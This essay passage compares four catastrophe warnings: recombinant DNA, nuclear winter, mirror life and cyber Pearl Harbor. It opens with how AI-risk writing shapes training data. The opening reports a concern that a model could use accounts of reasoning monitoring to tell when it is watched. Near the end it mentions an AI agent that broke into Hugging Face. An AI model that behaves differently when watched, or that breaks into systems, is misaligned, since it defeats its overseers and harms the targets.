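If people stopped writing about AI risk, it could also become harder to write examples of AI behaving well. Tice and colleagues based their questions on published writing about AI risk, then built their synthetic documents around those questions. In many of the documents about good behaviour, the AI considers a harmful action and rejects it, so someone had to describe the danger before anyone could write these examples.

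The case for keeping some technical details out of training data is stronger. Tice and colleagues point out that a model could use accounts of how developers monitor its written reasoning to infer when someone is watching. Training on stories about well-behaved AI would not remove that knowledge, so developers may need to filter out the accounts of monitoring even if they leave the science fiction in.

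## What did catastrophe scenarios do in other fields?

Catastrophe warnings in four other fields had different results. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and everyone did. The scientists who warned of nuclear winter in 1983 reached a mass audience, but the US government lost interest after later models gave milder results. Warnings about mirror life have persuaded several funders not to pay for it, though no moratorium is in force. American officials have warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the 1990s, but most of the damage since then has come from more ordinary attacks.

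### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different species. They put this recombinant DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied it as it multiplied. But some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including ones that cause disease, so a gene from a cancer virus might spread from a laboratory to the public.

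In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria the ability to make toxins or new combinations of antibiotic resistance. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only that scientists think carefully before doing a third kind, which used ordinary animal DNA. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

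The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose experiments had made much of this work possible. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they did not describe an epidemic or give the danger a name. Their case for the pause did not depend on an imagined disaster, though readers could find one in *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's 1969 thriller about a deadly microbe.

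Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace it. They agreed that each experiment's containment should match its estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

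In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos calls the Asilomar meeting "incredibly messy and human", though people now often cite it as a model of scientists governing themselves. He says the participants did not start on guidelines until lawyers brought up liability.

Experiments suggested that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. In one test, NIH scientists working in a maximum-security laboratory put the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and exposed mice to them. The mice rarely became infected, and the bacteria were far less dangerous than the virus. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Human insulin made by bacteria was on sale by 1982.

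The pause on the riskiest experiments lasted only about seven months, and strict rules followed for a few years. This seems a fairly small burden for finding out that the danger was small, especially as nobody could have known it in 1974. Still, the alarm could be seen as a mistake, and Paul Berg himself wavered. In a 1977 television interview, which the history of science magazine Distillations quotes, he said the pause had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would do if he had to choose again. By then the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had temporarily stopped some of the work at Harvard, and Congress was considering several bills to regulate it, none of which passed.

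### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a model of how nuclear war would affect the climate. Burning cities would send up soot, which would block sunlight and cool the ground. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain, can stay there for years. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in the middle of the continents fell to between −15°C and −25°C within weeks. Even 100 megatons could have a similar effect if the bombs fell on cities.

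Sagan, the best-known astronomer in America, publicized the results before the paper came out. In October he described them in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the country, and at a public conference in Washington. He also published an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, arguing that the danger might begin at around 500 to 2,000 warheads and that the superpowers, which had tens of thousands, should cut their arsenals below that level.

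The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or oceans to supply heat. Turco and his colleagues knew about these limits and had tried to allow for some of them. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, reported results from a three-dimensional model that included winds and the oceans' heat. The cooling was much milder and shorter, closer to autumn than to winter. They still thought the cooling could ruin harvests but considered the most apocalyptic outcome extremely unlikely.

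The milder result did not have to discredit the idea, since failed harvests can starve far more people than the bombs kill. But Sagan had based a policy and a threshold on the early numbers, so critics could treat the revision as a defeat. The scenario was also compatible with different policies. In 1985 the US Defense Department accepted that severe cooling was possible and cited it in support of deterrence and missile defence, which it already favoured. Mikhail Gorbachev said that research on nuclear winter had encouraged him to act on disarmament, but he was speaking many years later and had plenty of other reasons to want fewer weapons.

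Sagan's forecast about Kuwait did more lasting damage. As war approached in January 1991, he warned that smoke from burning oil wells could rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Iraqi troops then set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky beneath it and lowered temperatures around the Gulf, but very little reached the stratosphere, and Asian harvests did not suffer. Sagan later included the forecast in a published list of his own mistakes.

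The Kuwait fires were a poor test of nuclear winter, because a row of burning wells does not heat the air the way a burning city does. But the forecast about them was the only one of its kind that the public had been able to check, and it had failed. Later wildfires gave some support to the disputed part of the theory. After huge forest fires in western Canada in 2017, sunlight warmed the dark smoke and lifted it from about 12 to 23 kilometres, well into the stratosphere, where it stayed for months.

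Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007 with studies of a possible regional war between India and Pakistan. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a blog essay, reports that newer models of large wars again show abrupt cooling, which would begin within weeks and be worst two to three years later. It also notes that a 2018 study from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, disputed how severe the effects would be. Much of the disagreement is about how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise, which researchers can't test on a real city.

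*Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, which summarises a 2024 report by James Scouras, Lauren Ice and Megan Proper of Johns Hopkins University, says that US government interest in the subject had collapsed since the 1980s. Congress authorised a new study in 2021, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee followed the chain from explosions to fires, smoke, climate and food, found major uncertainties at every stage, and did not choose a side. Someone could have made its recommendations in 1986. It recommended that US agencies support projects in which different groups run their models on the same cases. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, it also wanted researchers to look less at extreme cases and more at the range of possible outcomes.

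### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life uses left-handed amino acids to make proteins and right-handed building blocks to make DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

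In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that a mirror organism could cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They published a 299-page technical report at the same time, so critics could examine the whole argument from the start.

A mirror bacterium could not use many ordinary nutrients, because they would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* grows well on them, so its mirror version should too. Bacteria regularly enter animals through small breaks in the skin and gut. The immune system normally clears them using receptors that are themselves left- or right-handed, so it might not detect a mirror bacterium. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells need, and did not reliably trigger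 antibodies. Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror one, and many predators might be unable to eat it.

A mirror bacterium would be close to the artificial "bacteria" that Drexler imagined in 1986, but it avoids Jones's objection that engineers could hardly outdo billions of years of evolution. Its makers could copy an organism that had already evolved instead of designing one, and the copy would have fewer natural enemies.

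Adamala and colleagues did not trust safeguards to contain mirror bacteria. Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, much as the Foresight guidelines proposed for replicators. But the bacterium might evolve to live without the chemical, or other people could remove the dependence. They therefore recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They also recommended that nobody make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted no new limits on the study of individual mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs.

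Chemists at Purdue University had briefly pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, but hardly anyone followed this up. Ornes describes a 2019 workshop at which about 30 biologists and ethicists, none of them immunologists, chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project for the US National Science Foundation. That year the foundation awarded $4 million to a group that included Kate Adamala, who was later the first author of the warning.

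In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, began funding the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to study threats including mirror life. In 2022 Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists whether the worries were justified, and by early 2024 a large group was trying to disprove the danger. The immunologist Timothy Hand thought at first that antibodies could match any shape, mirrored or not. He changed his mind when he considered that the body has to detect an invader before it makes antibodies. Many of these people had spent years working towards synthetic cells, so critics could not easily accuse them of hostility to the field.

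Warnings about mirror life got results quickly. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund work towards mirror organisms. A bioethics committee at UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for clear "red lines". A conference on the 50th anniversary of Asilomar produced a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks.

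Still, in *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) found no moratorium in force. Britain's main public research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in London, was disappointed because he thought a promise not to pursue mirror life directly should be uncontroversial. The scientists who signed the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, so a promise would barely restrict researchers but would also have little effect in the short run.

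Some scientists doubt the danger of mirror bacteria. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quoted the Texas biologist Andrew Ellington, who expects the bacteria to compete badly and survive poorly. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, argues in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He adds that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and should still work. According to Ireland, early computer simulations suggest that few antibiotics would work, but the evidence on immunity is less certain.

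The other dispute is about where research should stop. A cell makes its proteins with ribosomes, each built from more than 50 proteins and several strands of RNA. Adamala would stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks the remaining gap is very large and that mirror ribosomes could produce useful medicines. At a September 2025 workshop, described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants suggested both that a mirror ribosome might be a red line and that it was too early to settle on measures to reduce the risk.

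The biologists of the 1970s could settle much of their argument by putting risky DNA into bacteria in a secure laboratory and exposing mice to them. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for mirror life, because it would require creating the organism that researchers want to prevent. Researchers can study how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, and Fady's organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is offering grants for such work. These experiments might show that the danger is smaller than people feared. But the results would have to be very reassuring to justify building a mirror bacterium, particularly as mirror molecules alone could provide most of its benefits.

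### Cyber Pearl Harbor

In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack on the computers the country depended on. Leon Panetta, then US defense secretary, gave the best-known version of the warning in October 2012. He described attackers derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminating the water supply and shutting down the power grid across much of the country. He wanted Congress to pass a bill on security standards for critical infrastructure, but the Senate blocked it that November. President Obama issued an executive order the following February, which led to voluntary standards.

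At least part of Panetta's scenario was technically possible. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, though engineers restored it within hours. Earlier that year James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress that a catastrophic attack was unlikely. He expected a continuing series of small and medium attacks whose damage would add up.

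Clapper's forecast has held up better than Panetta's. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, mostly from fraud. The criminals who forced the Colonial Pipeline company to stop pumping fuel to the eastern United States in 2021 got in with a leaked password to an old account that didn't require a second proof of identity. The worst single attack was NotPetya, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine in 2017. It spread from machine to machine, partly through a flaw for which a fix had been available for three months, and did about $10 billion of damage around the world, according to the White House. The attack was catastrophic for some companies, but it caused no explosions or derailments.

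The warnings may have helped prevent the attack they described, since power companies improved their defences and governments may have feared retaliation, but this is hard to test. The danger remains. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had gained access to US energy, water and transport systems, apparently so they could disrupt them in a crisis.

So far, attackers have mostly used AI to carry out ordinary attacks faster. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought good security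 practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Good practice would not stop every attack. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, used a previously unknown flaw.

There is little evidence that the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" made anyone neglect passwords. Ordinary security is tedious and expensive, and companies would probably have neglected it anyway. The phrase could in principle have contributed, because a company that pictures a military attack might reasonably leave its defence to the armed forces. But people can see the value of changing an old password without a story about derailed trains.

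### Comparing the four

The table compares the four warnings, and the last column covers events up to November 2026.

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Analysis at the time | What they asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists doing the research | A one-page letter admitting the lack of data | A pause on two kinds of experiment, a committee and a meeting | Everyone paused; guidelines in 1976, relaxed from 1978 |
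| Nuclear winter | Atmospheric scientists and an astronomer | A simple climate model | Far fewer nuclear weapons | Wide publicity, milder results, loss of official interest, later revival |
| Mirror life | Biologists, some of whom had hoped to make it | A 299-page report | No research aimed at making mirror organisms | Some funders refused to pay; no moratorium; experts still dispute the risk |
| Cyber Pearl Harbor | Security writers and officials | Mostly analogy and imagined attacks | Security standards and stronger defences | Mostly voluntary standards; ordinary intrusions and fraud continued |

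Thorough analysis does not by itself explain the differences in response. Berg and colleagues had the least data and got the fastest response. Their request was also the easiest to grant, because a fairly small number of laboratories had to pause a few kinds of experiments for a few months, and the NIH funded much of the work. Sagan was asking two hostile governments to give up most of their nuclear weapons, and even a perfect climate model would probably not have persuaded them.

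It may also have helped that the biologists in both cases were warning about their own research. They knew which experiments mattered, and they had something to lose by speaking. Drexler also warned about a technology he had proposed himself, but this did not help him, because he had no laboratory that could stop work and no standing among the chemists he needed to persuade.

These four cases can't prove a rule. They are all famous, so they leave out warnings that were forgotten because the danger was imaginary or because someone quietly dealt with it. They also aren't independent, since the scientists worried about mirror life knew about Asilomar and deliberately borrowed from it. Two of the outcomes are still open. If a mirror bacterium turns out to be feeble, or if someone makes one in secret, people will judge the 2024 warning very differently.
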